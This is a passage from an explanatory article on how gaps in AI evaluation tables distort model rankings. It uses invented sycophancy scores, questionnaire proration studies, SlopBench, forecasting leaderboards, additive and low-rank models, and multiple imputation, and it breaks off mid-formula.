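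B scored higher than A in both scenarios where the two have scores, S2 and S3, but still ended up with the lower mean. The same thing can happen on public leaderboards. In a July 2026 account of its method, BenchLM, a site that ranks language models, described a model that ranked below another it had beaten on 27 of their 32 shared benchmarks. In an invented example, the stronger model leads by 2 points on 27 benchmarks and trails by 2 on the other five, so it is 1.4 points ahead on average. If it also has scores on eight harder benchmarks that the other model lacks, and those scores average 30 points below its mean on the first 32, its mean over all 40 drops by 6 points and it falls behind.

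A count of wins does not prove that a ranking is wrong, though. Even in a complete table, a model that won 27 comparisons by 1 point and lost 5 by 10 points would have the lower average. The BenchLM case also comes from the site's description of its own system rather than an outside audit.

### When the method is safe

The scenario term disappears if all scenarios have the same average score, whichever ones a model missed. But individual models' scores can still be wrong if some scenarios separate models more sharply than others. The most and least sycophantic models might score 6 and 4 in one scenario and 8 and 2 in another, so that both scenarios average 5. The most sycophantic model's true mean over the two is 7, but it gets 6 if only the first scenario produced a score and 8 if only the second did. Available-score averaging therefore needs scenarios with similar averages and a similar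 relation to the trait.

Scenarios in a behavioral test suite rarely all draw the same score. Evaluators deliberately mix mild and provoking situations, and identical scores would show little about when a model misbehaves.

The other option is to assign scenarios at random, so that no model is more likely than another to get the mild ones. A single draw can still favor one model, and with few scenarios it often does. In the running example, if a lottery removed one of the four scores from A and, independently, one from B, there would be 16 equally likely outcomes. A would wrongly rank above B in three of them: when A lost S1 and B lost S3 or S4, and when A lost S2 and B lost S4.

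A larger suite makes such accidents rare. With 100 scenarios, 25 at each of the four levels, and each model scored on its own random half, the average levels of A's and B's scenarios would typically differ by about 0.3 points. The true gap of 1 point would reverse roughly once in a thousand draws. But if A always missed the mildest quarter of the scenarios and B the most provoking quarter, the observed means would be 6 and 5 again, however large the suite.

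Scores that are missing completely at random (MCAR) do not always meet this standard, because some scenarios can still have more gaps than others. An evaluator might run S1 to S3 on every model but, because S4 is expensive, run it on only a random half. No score influences which cells are empty, so the gaps are MCAR. Yet every model without S4 gets a mean that is one point too low, because the other three scenarios are milder. Two equally sycophantic models would then differ by a point if only one of them was randomly selected for S4.

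An evaluator can partly correct this by averaging within groups of similar scenarios first and then averaging the groups. Grouping S1 with S2 as mild, and S3 with S4 as provoking, gives A a mild mean of 4 and a provoking mean of 7, for an overall score of 5.5. B gets the same means and overall score. The tie is still wrong, since B should be a point higher, but it is less misleading than ranking A above B. The method works only if the evaluator knows which scenarios are alike and has at least one score in each group.

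### Evidence from questionnaires

Psychologists have argued about this method for years, because people skip questions and researchers still want a total. Mazza, Enders and Ruehlman (2015) tested proration in simulations and found bias even when the gaps were MCAR. The bias was more than negligible when the questions differed in their averages or in their correlations with each other, the two conditions described above. They urged researchers to replace proration with full-information maximum likelihood, which fits a statistical model to all the available answers without filling in the missing ones.

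Gutenkunst and Bell (2022), in *Managing missing items in the Fagerström Test for Nicotine Dependence*, reached a much friendlier verdict. The test has six questions and a total from 0 to 10. They started from 38,334 callers to an Arizona helpline for smokers who had answered every question, drew samples of 52 or 788 people, and deleted between 1 and 35 percent of the answers. For each combination of settings they made 1,000 datasets. Then they compared six methods:

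- keeping only people with no gaps
- counting a single missing answer as zero and dropping anyone with more
- filling gaps with the average answer other people gave to that question
- the same, but only for people who had answered at least half the questions
- proration, also limited to people who had answered at least half
- copying the answers of a similar person

In one set of simulations, the chance of missing answers depended on the smoker's gender and on whether they smoked at home. Counting missing answers as zero made the group average up to 4 percent too low, while every other method came within 0.2 percent of the true average. In the other set, more dependent smokers were more likely to have missing answers, and every method gave averages that were too low. The error reached 11 percent for keeping only complete answers and 6 percent for proration, though proration's error was only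 0.3 percent when 9 percent of answers were missing. Proration also weakened the relation between dependence and a rule about smoking at home by at most 4 percent, compared with up to 37 percent for filling in other people's average answer. The researchers recommended proration overall.

The two results are compatible. The smoking questions had unequal averages, from about 30 to 67 percent of the maximum points, but in the simulation every question was equally likely to go missing. A person who lost a high-scoring question was therefore balanced by another who lost a low-scoring one. The researchers list this equal chance of going missing as a limitation. They also left out MCAR gaps, reasoning that these mainly shrink the sample. That is true when every question has the same chance of being blank, but not in the S4 example. An AI evaluation with scenarios that are expensive or that only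 some models can run is closer to the case Mazza and colleagues warned about.

Caution is also needed because Gutenkunst and Bell measured errors in group averages and in a relation across a group, where one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Someone choosing between two AI models needs each model's score to be right. *Handling missing items in the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (HADS)* (Bell, Fairclough and colleagues, 2016) examined individual scores. In its simulation, each answer from half of the people had a 50 percent chance of being deleted, so a quarter of all answers were missing. Filling gaps in the depression questions with the person's average on the remaining depression questions produced almost no bias, 0.004 points when deletion was random. But the same method had an imprecision of 2.316 on the researchers' measure of how far individual scores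 strayed, so individual scores can be unreliable even when their average is almost exactly right.

Bell and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with a person's average over the whole questionnaire, including the anxiety questions. This gave a larger bias (0.083 points) but less imprecision (1.638). An evaluator who fills a missing sycophancy score from a model's other traits faces a similar tradeoff, because the estimate draws on more scores but some of them measure traits other than sycophancy.

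Researchers still use proration. *Handling Item-Level Missing Data in Linear Regression*, a tutorial in a journal of the Association for Psychological Science, teaches six approaches, one of which combines proration with either dropping incomplete cases or full-information maximum likelihood.

### A small share of gaps in SlopBench

SlopBench is an example of available-score averaging in an AI evaluation with very few gaps. Each of the 18 models was supposed to complete 112 writing tasks ten times. Of the 20,160 expected outputs, 232 (1.15 percent) were missing. Roongta and colleagues averaged the scores for the rest without penalizing models for the missing ones.

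The missing outputs were spread unevenly across models. Fifteen models had none. Muse Spark 1.1 was missing 140, GPT-5.6 Luna was missing 77, and GLM 5.2 was missing the remaining 15. All of Luna's gaps were in workplace chat, where it had no output for six of the 27 tasks. Muse Spark had no output for five of the 27 essay tasks, and it also had the best essay score of any model, 15.2. If those five tasks tend to produce more repetitive writing than the other 22, part of its lead comes from having missed them.

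Scores depend partly on the task. For repeated openings, the measure on which the models varied most, Roongta and colleagues attribute 61 percent of the explained variation to the model and 39 percent to the task. A few outputs can also change an average substantially. DeepSeek V4 Pro usually stayed well under the length limit, but three of its 1,120 replies ran past 2,100 words on a task that asked for 25 to 70, which gave it the worst length score of all 18 models, 19.2. Capping the penalty for each reply would have reduced that score to 8.3. If those three calls had failed, averaging only the available scores would have given DeepSeek a much better length score, and the missing 0.3 percent of its outputs would have looked too small to worry about. The same problem applies to traits such as deception, where a model may behave well in nearly every run and very badly in a few.

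To check the effect of the gaps, the researchers rescored every model using only the tasks that all 18 had completed. The best and worst models, Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large, kept their places, while seven models in between changed rank. All seven stayed within their previously published rank intervals, which the researchers had computed by redrawing the tasks at random 500 times.

This result means that the gaps moved models no further in the ranking than a different choice of tasks might have. But the intervals are wide. Only Mistral Large's covers a single rank, and DeepSeek's spans ten. Rescoring also used fewer tasks for every model, so some of the seven changes may have come from that instead of the gaps. The check supports the benchmark's broad ranking but gives no reason to trust the exact order of neighboring models in the middle of the table.

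### Minimum-coverage rules

Many questionnaires allow proration only for people who have answered enough questions. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Missing data considerations for patient reported outcome measures in randomized controlled trials*, reviewed 87 health questionnaires and found that those scored as a mean commonly require answers to more than half the questions, known as the "Half Rule". Some studies set stricter limits. *Evaluating a brief imagery-based intervention for adolescent depression*, a trial protocol, allows at most 20 percent of answers to be missing where a scale has no guidance of its own, and *A Multidimensional Approach to Assessing Factors Impacting Health-Related Quality of Life* allows up to a third to be missing on several scales. Perley-Robertson and colleagues examined how developers of criminal risk scales had set their limits and concluded that the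 limits did not appear to be based on evidence.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated drug trial. Their simpler questionnaire had six questions, and the true effect of the drug was 4.39 points on a 100-point scale. When patients with gaps left up to three questions blank, averaging their other answers gave a typical error of 1.31 to 1.40 points in the estimated effect. Two methods that discarded any questionnaire with a gap had larger errors of 1.65 and 1.70. With four or five blanks, the error from averaging rose to between 1.50 and 1.78. This supports setting the cutoff near one half, but only when the gaps are unrelated to what the missing answers would have been. When patients were more likely to skip questions on which they would have scored high, the error reached as much as 1.77 even with fewer than three blanks.

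The simulated questions also all had the same average at the start of the trial, so the simulation gives little evidence about suites that mix mild and provoking scenarios. The rule fails on such a suite in the running example. All three models there have at least half their scores, so a minimum of 50 percent keeps them all and leaves A and B in the wrong order. Raising the minimum to 75 percent excludes only C, the one model whose mean is correct.

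Requiring a minimum coverage limits the worst possible error. On a scale from 0 to 10, a model's observed mean can be wrong by at most 10 × (1 − p), where p is the fraction of scores present. The limit is 5 points at half coverage, 2 points at 80 percent and 1 point at 90 percent. Two models' means can be wrong in opposite directions, so an observed gap of 1 point guarantees the right order only if both models have coverage above 95 percent. Errors will usually be far smaller, but a reader who doesn't know why the scores are missing can't rule out errors this large.

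When a quarter of the answers were missing in the simulation by Bell and colleagues, the half rule cut the imprecision of individual depression scores from 2.316 to 0.617, but it left only 40 of 52 people with a score. A clinical trial can often absorb such a loss. In a comparison of a few AI models, however, the excluded model may be the one the reader wanted to know about, and it may have been excluded because it refused or crashed so often.

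Their results also show why a minimum should apply to each model and each trait, not to the whole table. In two of their simulations, 10 percent of all answers were missing. The imprecision was 0.526 when half of the people could have gaps and lost about a fifth of their answers, but 0.986 when a fifth of the people could have gaps and lost about half. SlopBench's overall coverage is 98.85 percent, which would pass almost any minimum for the whole table, yet Luna's chat score is based on only 71 percent of the intended outputs.

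Gutenkunst and Bell set their threshold at roughly 10 percent missing, above which they advise researchers to keep the prorated score but repeat the analysis with another method and report both. For a behavioral profile, this keeps every model in the comparison and lets readers see whether a model's rank depends on the method. It works best if the evaluator also lists which scenarios each model missed. A and B both have coverage of three in four, but readers need the list to see that one skipped the mildest test and the other the hardest.

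## Comparing models on the scenarios they share

"Pairwise averaging" can mean two different things. Sometimes it refers to available-score averaging, in which each of two models keeps all of its own scores. It can also mean averaging only over the scenarios in which both models have scores, which is shared-scenario comparison. In the running example, this avoids the mistake that put A above B:

| Comparison | Shared scenarios | Differences | Mean | True difference |
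|---|---|---|---|---|
| B − A | S2, S3 | 5 − 4, 7 − 6 | 1 | 1 |
| A − C | S4 | 8 − 7 | 1 | 1 |
| B − C | S1 | 3 − 1 | 2 | 2 |

All three differences are correct because the scenario's level is part of both scores and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

The three models in the running example have to be compared in pairs because no scenario has scores for all three. The SlopBench check used only tasks that all 18 models had completed, but the same rule would leave no scenarios to compare here.

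A difference on shared scenarios also describes only those scenarios. If A's missing S1 score were 9 instead of 2, A's true mean would be 6.75, above B's 6, but B would still be one point ahead on S2 and S3.

### Cycles, noise and pairs with no overlap

Because each pair is compared on different scenarios, the results can contradict each other. Here are sycophancy scores for three more invented models, each asked for feedback on two of three pieces of writing:

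| Model | Poem | Business plan | Political essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 6 | – | 4 |
| G | 4 | 6 | – |
| H | – | 4 | 6 |

F is two points more sycophantic than G on the poem, G is two points more sycophantic than H on the business plan, and H is two points more sycophantic than F on the essay. No ranking fits all three results. This can't happen in a complete table, because every pair is compared on the same scenarios, so the mean differences F − G, G − H and H − F add up to zero.

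Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, studied this problem in ratings of films and other products, where most people rate only a few items. They add up the differences around each triangle of items and call the total the "curl". The curl is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 for F, G and H, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for the running example. They point out that a cycle is not necessarily an error. F may really flatter poets more than essayists, and then a single sycophancy score describes it badly. Checking triangles is not enough when some pairs have no overlap, because a loop of six items can be inconsistent even if every triangle has zero curl.

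Small overlaps also make the differences noisy. Suppose a model's score in the same scenario varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. A difference based on one shared scenario then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so two models that are truly one point apart come out in the wrong order about 24 percent of the time. With 25 shared scenarios, the standard deviation falls to 0.28 and this almost never happens. Differences in how models react to particular scenarios add further variation.

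Even a large set of shared scenarios may not show which model ranks higher. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared teams of AI bots and professional forecasters on 99 questions. According to *FutureEval spring results*, the bots' head-to-head score was −1.25, where 0 means equal performance and a negative number means the bots did worse. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports such an interval for every pair of models, computed only from questions that both answered. Evaluators of behavioral traits could likewise report an interval for each pair of models, using only the scenarios they share.

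If two models share no scenarios at all, there is nothing to subtract. Any comparison between them has to go through other models.

### Connectedness and the additive model

The table is connected if lines drawn between every two models that share a scenario form a path from any model to any other. In the running example, all three models are joined directly. If B had no S1 score, B and C would share no scenario, but they could still be compared through A. B is one point above A, and A is one point above C, so B should be two points above C.

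If a table splits into two unconnected groups, the scores cannot show how the models in one group compare with those in the other. One group may have higher scores because its models are more sycophantic or because its scenarios are more provoking, and both explanations fit the scores equally well.

In a connected table, an additive model can use all the links at once:

score = model effect + scenario effect + error

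Least squares chooses the effects that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible over the filled cells. Only differences between models matter, so one model's effect can be fixed at 0. Jiang and colleagues work directly with the mean differences between pairs, weighting each pair by the number of raters it shares. In the running example, with A fixed at 0 and b and c for the effects of B and C, the quantity to minimize is

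2 × (b − 1)² + (−c − 1)² + (b − c − 2)²

The first term counts double because A and B share two scenarios. Setting b = 1 and c = −1 makes every term zero. Subtracting these effects from the scores gives scenario effects of 2, 4, 6 and 8, which average 5. Adding 5 to each model's effect gives the correct means of 5 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C.

Every scenario here has the same number of models, so fitting pairs gives the same model effects as fitting cells. If the numbers differed, this weighting of pairs would give extra influence to scenarios with many models.

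The method is more useful when the scores contain errors. Suppose C had an unusually good run in S4 and scored 5 instead of 7. A direct comparison would then put C three points below A, while the comparison through B would still imply a gap of one point. Least squares gives b = 0.6 and c = −2.2, so the estimated gap between A and C is 2.2 points, which is too large but closer to the truth than 3. The A–B estimate differs from the direct comparison by 0.4 points and the other two differ by 0.8, because twice as many scenarios support the A–B difference.

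For F, G and H, least squares gives all three models the same effect and leaves an error of two points in every comparison. Jiang and colleagues recommend publishing the size of these errors with any ranking, because large errors mean that no single ranking describes the data well. If the errors come mostly from triangles, a coarse ranking may still be reliable even if the order of closely ranked models is not.

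A simpler adjustment subtracts each scenario's average score from the scores in it and then averages the results for each model. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, does this for multiple-choice questions. In the running example, the adjustment puts the models in the right order, at −0.75 for C, −0.17 for A and 0.67 for B, but shrinks the gap between B and C from 2 points to 1.42. A scenario's average depends on which models were scored in it. For example, S4 looks less provoking than it is because B, the most sycophantic model, has no score there. Least squares corrects for this by estimating the model and scenario effects together.

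Both methods assume that a change of scenario moves every model's score by the same amount, as it does in the running example. In practice, scores near the top or bottom of a scale have less room to move, and some scenarios separate models more sharply than others. Logistic latent variable models allow for both.

### How forecasters handle skipped questions

Forecasting researchers have dealt with these problems for years, because forecasters often skip questions and AI models released at different times face different ones. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

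ForecastBench, which compares AI models with human forecasters, originally averaged raw Brier scores. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, this stopped working once forecasters had answered different questions. They now estimate how difficult each question is and adjust for it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

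adjusted score = raw score − question difficulty + average difficulty

For questions generated from datasets, the difficulty comes from an additive model like the one above, with an effect for each forecaster and each question. For questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench's main leaderboard uses the error of the market's forecast as the difficulty. The market works like an extra forecaster that has answered every question, so two models can be compared even if they share no questions.

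The ForecastBench results from autumn 2025 show how much a comparison can depend on indirect links. Expert "superforecasters" had an adjusted score of 0.081 and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. They had no questions in common, because the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes the same criticism of later rankings. The adjustment is reasonable, but every link adds error. If each link has a standard error of 0.01 and the errors are independent, a chain of four has a standard error of 0.02, as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

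Metaculus builds its AI leaderboard by combining head-to-head score differences into one skill score per model, with GPT-4o fixed at 0. It uses only forecasts made within a year of the model's first forecast, because models tend to get worse as their training data ages. Without this limit, the skill score would mix a model's early performance with its later decline.

Epidemiologists often use ratios instead of differences. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) divides one model's mean score by another's on the targets they share, then takes the geometric mean of each model's ratios. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) rescales these means so that a simple baseline model gets 1. If no forecasts are missing, the rescaled score equals the model's mean score divided by the baseline's.

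Ratios work well when errors grow with the size of the quantity being forecast, but they can mislead when models differ by a fixed number of points. For example, B's sycophancy score is three times C's in S1, their only shared scenario, but B's true mean is 1.5 times C's.

The scoringutils paper suggests comparing only models that cover at least half the targets, so that every pair overlaps. This threshold is very slightly too low. C has scores only in S1 and S4, so a model with scores only in S2 and S3 would also cover half the scenarios but share none with C. Requiring more than half guarantees an overlap. For example, two models that each cover 60 percent of the scenarios must share at least 20 percent.

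Coverage can also differ for good reasons. In the example data in scoringutils' *Handling missing forecasts*, one of four models forecasts COVID-19 deaths but not cases. Keeping only targets that every model covers removes all the case forecasts. Keeping targets that three quarters of the models cover retains the case forecasts, but the models' average scores again cover different targets. The guide therefore recommends checking which forecasts are missing, and why, before choosing a method.

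### Adjusting 27,803 agent runs

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, applied an additive adjustment to behavioral traits. They collected 345,667 trajectories, which are step-by-step records of AI agents at work, from 21 public benchmarks. The benchmarks had tested different models on different tasks with different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Filtering and sampling left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models, 12 types of task and 50 harnesses. The researchers measured 318 features of each agent's actions and language, such as how often it stated a plan or used words like "never".

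To make the models comparable, they fitted this equation to each feature:

feature value = overall level + task effect + harness effect + model effect + error

They then subtracted the estimated task and harness effects from every value. The equation is a mixed-effects model, which here means that task and harness effects can take any value, while the model effects are assumed to come from a normal distribution centered on zero. If the equation left out the model effects and one talkative model accounted for most of the runs on a harness, that model's talkativeness would be counted as part of the harness effect and subtracted.

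The researchers also removed trajectories from harnesses that had tested only one model, since those runs gave no way to separate the harness's effect from the model's. They kept only models with enough trajectories in at least two task types, which reduced the number of models from 129 to 80. They call these 80 models a "connected core".

Requiring two task types per model does not guarantee a connected table. If half the models had done only coding and web tasks and the other half only dialogue and office tasks, every model would meet the requirement, but the two halves would share no task types. This is unlikely here because several of the benchmarks cover many models and task types, but it is worth checking directly. Fitting a mixed-effects model would not reveal the problem, because it can compare unconnected groups by assuming that the AI models in each are alike on average.

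An additive adjustment also cannot remove effects that are specific to one model. If a harness makes GPT-5.5 plan more but has no effect on other models, part of that change remains in GPT-5.5's score. The researchers therefore tested whether differences between models held up across tasks. For each pair of task types that at least four models had done, they correlated those models' average feature values on one type with their averages on the other. They then averaged these correlations for each feature and kept features with an average of at least 0.3. Of the 179 features that had passed an earlier test of stability within tasks, 118 passed this one. A final test of how well each feature separated models left 79.

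A correlation based on only four models is very imprecise. An observed value of 0.3 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.93 to 0.98. Averaging over as many as 66 pairs of task types makes the result much more stable, but a plain average gives a correlation based on four models as much weight as one based on thirty. Weighting each correlation by the number of shared models would reduce the influence of those based on few models.

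The surviving features formed six groups, which the researchers named planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the most planful models, and GPT-5.1 was the least. The absolutist trait changed most when the researchers left out one type of task at a time. The two traits based on actions, planful and deliberate, rely on an AI model's labels. The model's agreement with a human on 56 steps was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adjusting for tasks and harnesses does not correct errors in these labels.

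### Correlations that cannot all be true

To find those groups, Zhao and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that explain the correlations among many measurements. They computed the correlations from one complete table, with a value for every model on every feature. Many behavioral profiles have no such table. An evaluator might have scored some models on sycophancy and deception, others on sycophancy and over-refusal, and others on deception and over-refusal. The evaluator could compute each correlation from the models scored on both traits, but each would then come from a different set of models.

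Suppose the results are these:

| | Sycophancy | Deception | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Deception | 0.9 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Over-refusal | 0.9 | −0.9 | 1 |

Each correlation is possible on its own, but no single set of models could produce all three. If deception and over-refusal both rise closely with sycophancy, they must also rise together, and the correlation between them must be at least 0.62. Rescale each trait to have a variance of 1, and subtract a model's deception and over-refusal scores from its sycophancy score. According to the table, the variance of the result is

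3 − 2(0.9) − 2(0.9) + 2(−0.9) = −2.4

A variance is an average of squares, so it can't be negative.

Factor analysis and related methods divide the total variance of the traits, which is 3 here, among dimensions. The amount assigned to each dimension is called its eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues for this table are 1.9, 1.9 and −0.8. The first two dimensions together would explain 127 percent of the variance and the third −27 percent. Given such a table, some programs stop with an error and others return results that mean little. *Evaluating the ICD-11 PTSD and Complex PTSD Constructs*, which combined factor analyses of a trauma questionnaire, excluded two studies because their tables had this defect.

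Very little missing data can cause the problem. *On near and the nearest correlation matrix* (2013) gives an example with the prices of four stocks and a currency over six days. Leaving out one day for a single pair produced an eigenvalue of −0.089. *Correlation Matrices in High Dimensions* (2026) notes that a table computed jointly from one sample never has a negative eigenvalue.

The usual repair is to replace the table with the closest valid one. In the example above, that changes the three correlations to 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. But if two of the original correlations were right and the third was a fluke, the repair distorts the two correct ones as much as it corrects the third. A valid table can also be misleading if its correlations describe different groups of models.

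Some researchers consider the risk small. *Community ambulation in older adults and people with OA*, a health study that computed its correlations pair by pair, cites evidence that invalid tables are rare even with 100 people and half the data missing. *Improved genetic discovery and fine-mapping resolution through multivariate latent factor analysis* used the same approach on blood measurements, with data from at least 25,515 people for every pair. Conditions are much less favorable in AI evaluations, which have perhaps a few dozen models and nearly as many traits. *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality*, a simulation of correlations between questionnaire answers, found invalid tables more often when there were few respondents and many variables.

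### Averaging over possible rankings

Another way to combine incomplete results is to use only the order of the models and ignore the size of the differences, which is useful when tests have different scales. Himmi and colleagues (2024) start with the ranking of the models that were scored on a task. They consider every way of inserting the missing models without changing that order, and average over the resulting complete rankings. Then they add up each model's average ranks across tasks, which is called a Borda count.

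In S1 of the running example, C is less sycophantic than B and A has no score. There are three possible complete rankings: A-C-B, C-A-B and C-B-A. Averaged over these, C has a rank of 4/3, A has 2 and B has 8/3. The researchers' algorithm gets such averages without listing every ranking, which would be impractical for large tables. Doing the same for the other scenarios gives:

| Model | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Average rank | With complete scores |
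|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4/3 | 2 | 2 | 4/3 | 1.67 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 8/3 | 1.83 | 2 |
| B | 8/3 | 8/3 | 8/3 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The order is right, but C and A are nearly tied, even though C is less sycophantic in every scenario.

The method pulls sparsely tested models toward the middle. It treats a missing model as equally likely to land in any position, so among N models its average rank on that task is (N + 1)/2. A model ranked r among the k that were scored gets r × (N + 1)/(k + 1). If few models were scored, this is also less extreme than the model's likely place. If C lost its S1 score as well, its average rank would rise to 1.83, tying it with A, although C did better in the one scenario they share. Least squares on the same scores would still put C one point below A.

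In an example from Himmi and colleagues, a model with no scores outranked three that had some. They deleted 18 of the 40 scores of ten language models on four types of task, which left one model, M5, with none. In the ranking they published, which omits one of the ten models, M5 came sixth of nine. M4 ranked lower because its only score, fifth of seven on its task, was slightly below average.

Available-score averaging did no better on the same table. It ranked M7 first because M7's only remaining score, 92.6, was on a task where every tested model scored at least 89. M7 was third of six on that task.

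In their main tests, the researchers randomly deleted scores from real benchmarks and checked how closely each method's ranking matched the one it gave with complete data. Their method's rankings changed less than those from averaging, especially when 5 to 40 percent of the scores were missing. This is good evidence that the method is stable, but the tests compared each method only with its own complete ranking, and random deletion doesn't favor models that miss the hardest tests. The stability also comes partly from the method's pull toward the middle. An average score is a reasonable guess about an untested model's capability, but the pull is a poor basis for calling its deception average.

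The researchers also provide a confidence interval for how often one model beats another. Its half-width is √(−ln δ / 2z), where z is the number of times the two were compared and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.1 and four tasks, the half-width is 0.54, so even a model that beat another on all four would not be reliably ahead. For M5, z is zero, so the interval cannot be computed. This is a good reason to list M5 as untested instead of sixth.

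## Filling gaps with predicted scores

Zero imputation fills a gap without using any other score, and available-score averaging in effect fills it with the model's own mean. An evaluator can usually do better by also using other models' scores in the missing scenario. Methods for this range from a plain average to a neural network trained on more than a million artificial tables. All of them assume that the missing score follows a pattern visible in the available scores.

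### The scenario's mean

The simplest prediction for a missing score is the scenario's mean over the models that have a score in it. In the running example these means are 2 for S1, 4.5 for S2, 6.5 for S3 and 7.5 for S4. The predictions are in bold:

| Model | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Filled mean | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **2** | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 7 | **7.5** | 5.625 | 6 |
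| C | 1 | **4.5** | **6.5** | 7 | 4.75 | 4 |

The order is right, but the gap between B and C shrinks from 2 points to 0.875. B's predicted score in S4 is 7.5, when it would have scored 9, and C's predicted scores in its missing scenarios are 4.5 and 6.5, when it would have scored 3 and 5. A's prediction happens to be exact because A lies midway between the other two.

If a model always scores d points above the scenario means and has coverage p, it appears to be only p × d points above them. For example, a model that scores 4 points above the means for deception, with half its scores missing, appears to be only 2 points above them. Gaps therefore make a badly behaved model look better than it is and a well-behaved one look worse.

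### Regression on the model's other scores

A scenario's mean is the same for every model, however the model behaved elsewhere. Regression uses that behavior. To predict S4 from S3, an evaluator takes the models with scores in both, fits a line, and reads off the prediction:

predicted y(m, S4) = a + b × y(m, S3)

The running example has too few scores for this. Only S2 and S3 have two models in common, and C, the only model missing either score, is missing both. Swapping the table's rows and columns, so that the line relates two models, works better. A and B both have scores for S2 and S3, and B's is one point higher each time, so the line predicts 9 for B in S4 and 2 for A in S1, both correct. With those two cells filled, the same method correctly predicts C's missing scores, 3 and 5. But a line through two points always fits perfectly, so with noisy scores these predictions would be unreliable.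 *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, which compares many ways of predicting benchmark scores, requires five shared scores before fitting a line and otherwise leaves the cell empty.

With several known scores, the evaluator can use them all at once. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, first standardizes each benchmark, so that a score of 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The predictions are then

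predicted z(missing) = R(missing, known) × R(known, known)⁻¹ × z(known)

where R holds the correlations between benchmarks. Smola adds 0.01 to the diagonal of the matrix being inverted, which keeps the result stable.

With one known score, the formula reduces to the correlation times that score, so regression also pulls predictions for unusual models toward the average. Suppose two scenarios have a correlation of 0.6 and a model scores 3 standard deviations above average in the first. Its predicted score in the second is 1.8. This is the best single guess because models that extreme in one scenario are usually less extreme in another, but it is too low for a model that is equally extreme in both. If two models would score 3 in both scenarios and the evaluator tests only one of them in the second, the tested model gets a 3 and the untested one gets a 1.8.

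### Low-rank matrix completion

Regression needs pairs of scenarios or models with enough scores in common. Matrix completion looks for a pattern in the whole table instead. It gives each model R numbers and each scenario R numbers, and predicts a score by multiplying them in pairs and adding up:

predicted y(m, s) = u₁(m) × v₁(s) + … + u_R(m) × v_R(s)

A table's rank is the smallest R for which this formula fits the table exactly. The complete running example has rank 2. Each model's two numbers are its level and 1, and each scenario's two numbers are 1 and its level, so the formula adds the model's level to the scenario's level.

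A basic version of the method works as follows:

1. Fill the gaps with rough guesses, such as scenario means.
2. Find the table of rank R closest to the filled table.
3. Copy that table's values into the gaps, and leave the measured scores as they were.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

Low rank alone does not determine the missing scores when few scores are known. A rank-2 table with three rows and four columns has ten free numbers, and the running example has only eight scores. The true values complete the table at rank 2, but other values do too, such as 2 for A in S1, 4 for B in S4, and 2.375 and 3.75 for C in S2 and S3. B's mean would then be 4.75, below A's 5. Practical methods choose among such tables by penalizing large values of u and v, which again favors unremarkable predictions.

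### Several filled tables instead of one

A filled table looks complete, so software will treat its predictions as measurements, whichever method produced them. This understates uncertainty in two ways. First, predictions vary less than real scores. If half the models lack a score in a scenario and all of them receive the scenario's mean, the standard deviation in that scenario falls by 29 percent. Second, software counts each prediction as another observation when it calculates the standard error of a model's mean, so the standard error comes out too small.

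Multiple imputation addresses both problems by filling the table several times. Each time, the evaluator draws a plausible regression line instead of using the best-fitting one, and adds a random error to each prediction as large as the line's typical miss. The evaluator then analyzes each table as if it were complete. Rubin devised the rules for combining the results. With K tables,

combined estimate = average of the K estimates

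total variance = W + (1 + 1/K) × V

where W is the average of the K squared standard errors and V is the variance of the K estimates around their average. W is the uncertainty that would remain in a complete table, V is the uncertainty caused by the gaps, and the extra V/K allows for using a limited number of tables.

Suppose B's scores for S4 in five filled tables are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. B's means are then 5.25, 5.5, 5.75, 6 and 6.25, which average 5.75 and have a variance of 0.156. If each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the mean of four scores has a squared standard error of 0.25. The total variance is 0.25 + 1.2 × 0.156 = 0.44, so the standard error is 0.66, compared with 0.5 from a single filled table.

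To compare two models, an evaluator should compute their difference within each table and combine the differences by the same rules. *Handling Item-Level Missing Data in Linear Regression* also covers multiple imputation of individual questionnaire answers. The usual versions of this method assume that scores are missing at random. If a judge failed specifically on the most sycophantic transcripts, the sycophancy scores in all five tables would be too low, and V would not reflect the error.

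### Predicting 8,568 missing benchmark scores

The largest test of these methods on AI models concerns capabilities. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, researchers at Microsoft collected public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks as of May 2026. The table had 2,604 scores and was 23.3 percent full. Their predictor, BenchPress, first stretches percentage scores near 0 and 100, using log(s / (100 − s)), and standardizes each benchmark. It then predicts

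score = overall mean + model offset + benchmark offset + rank-2 correction

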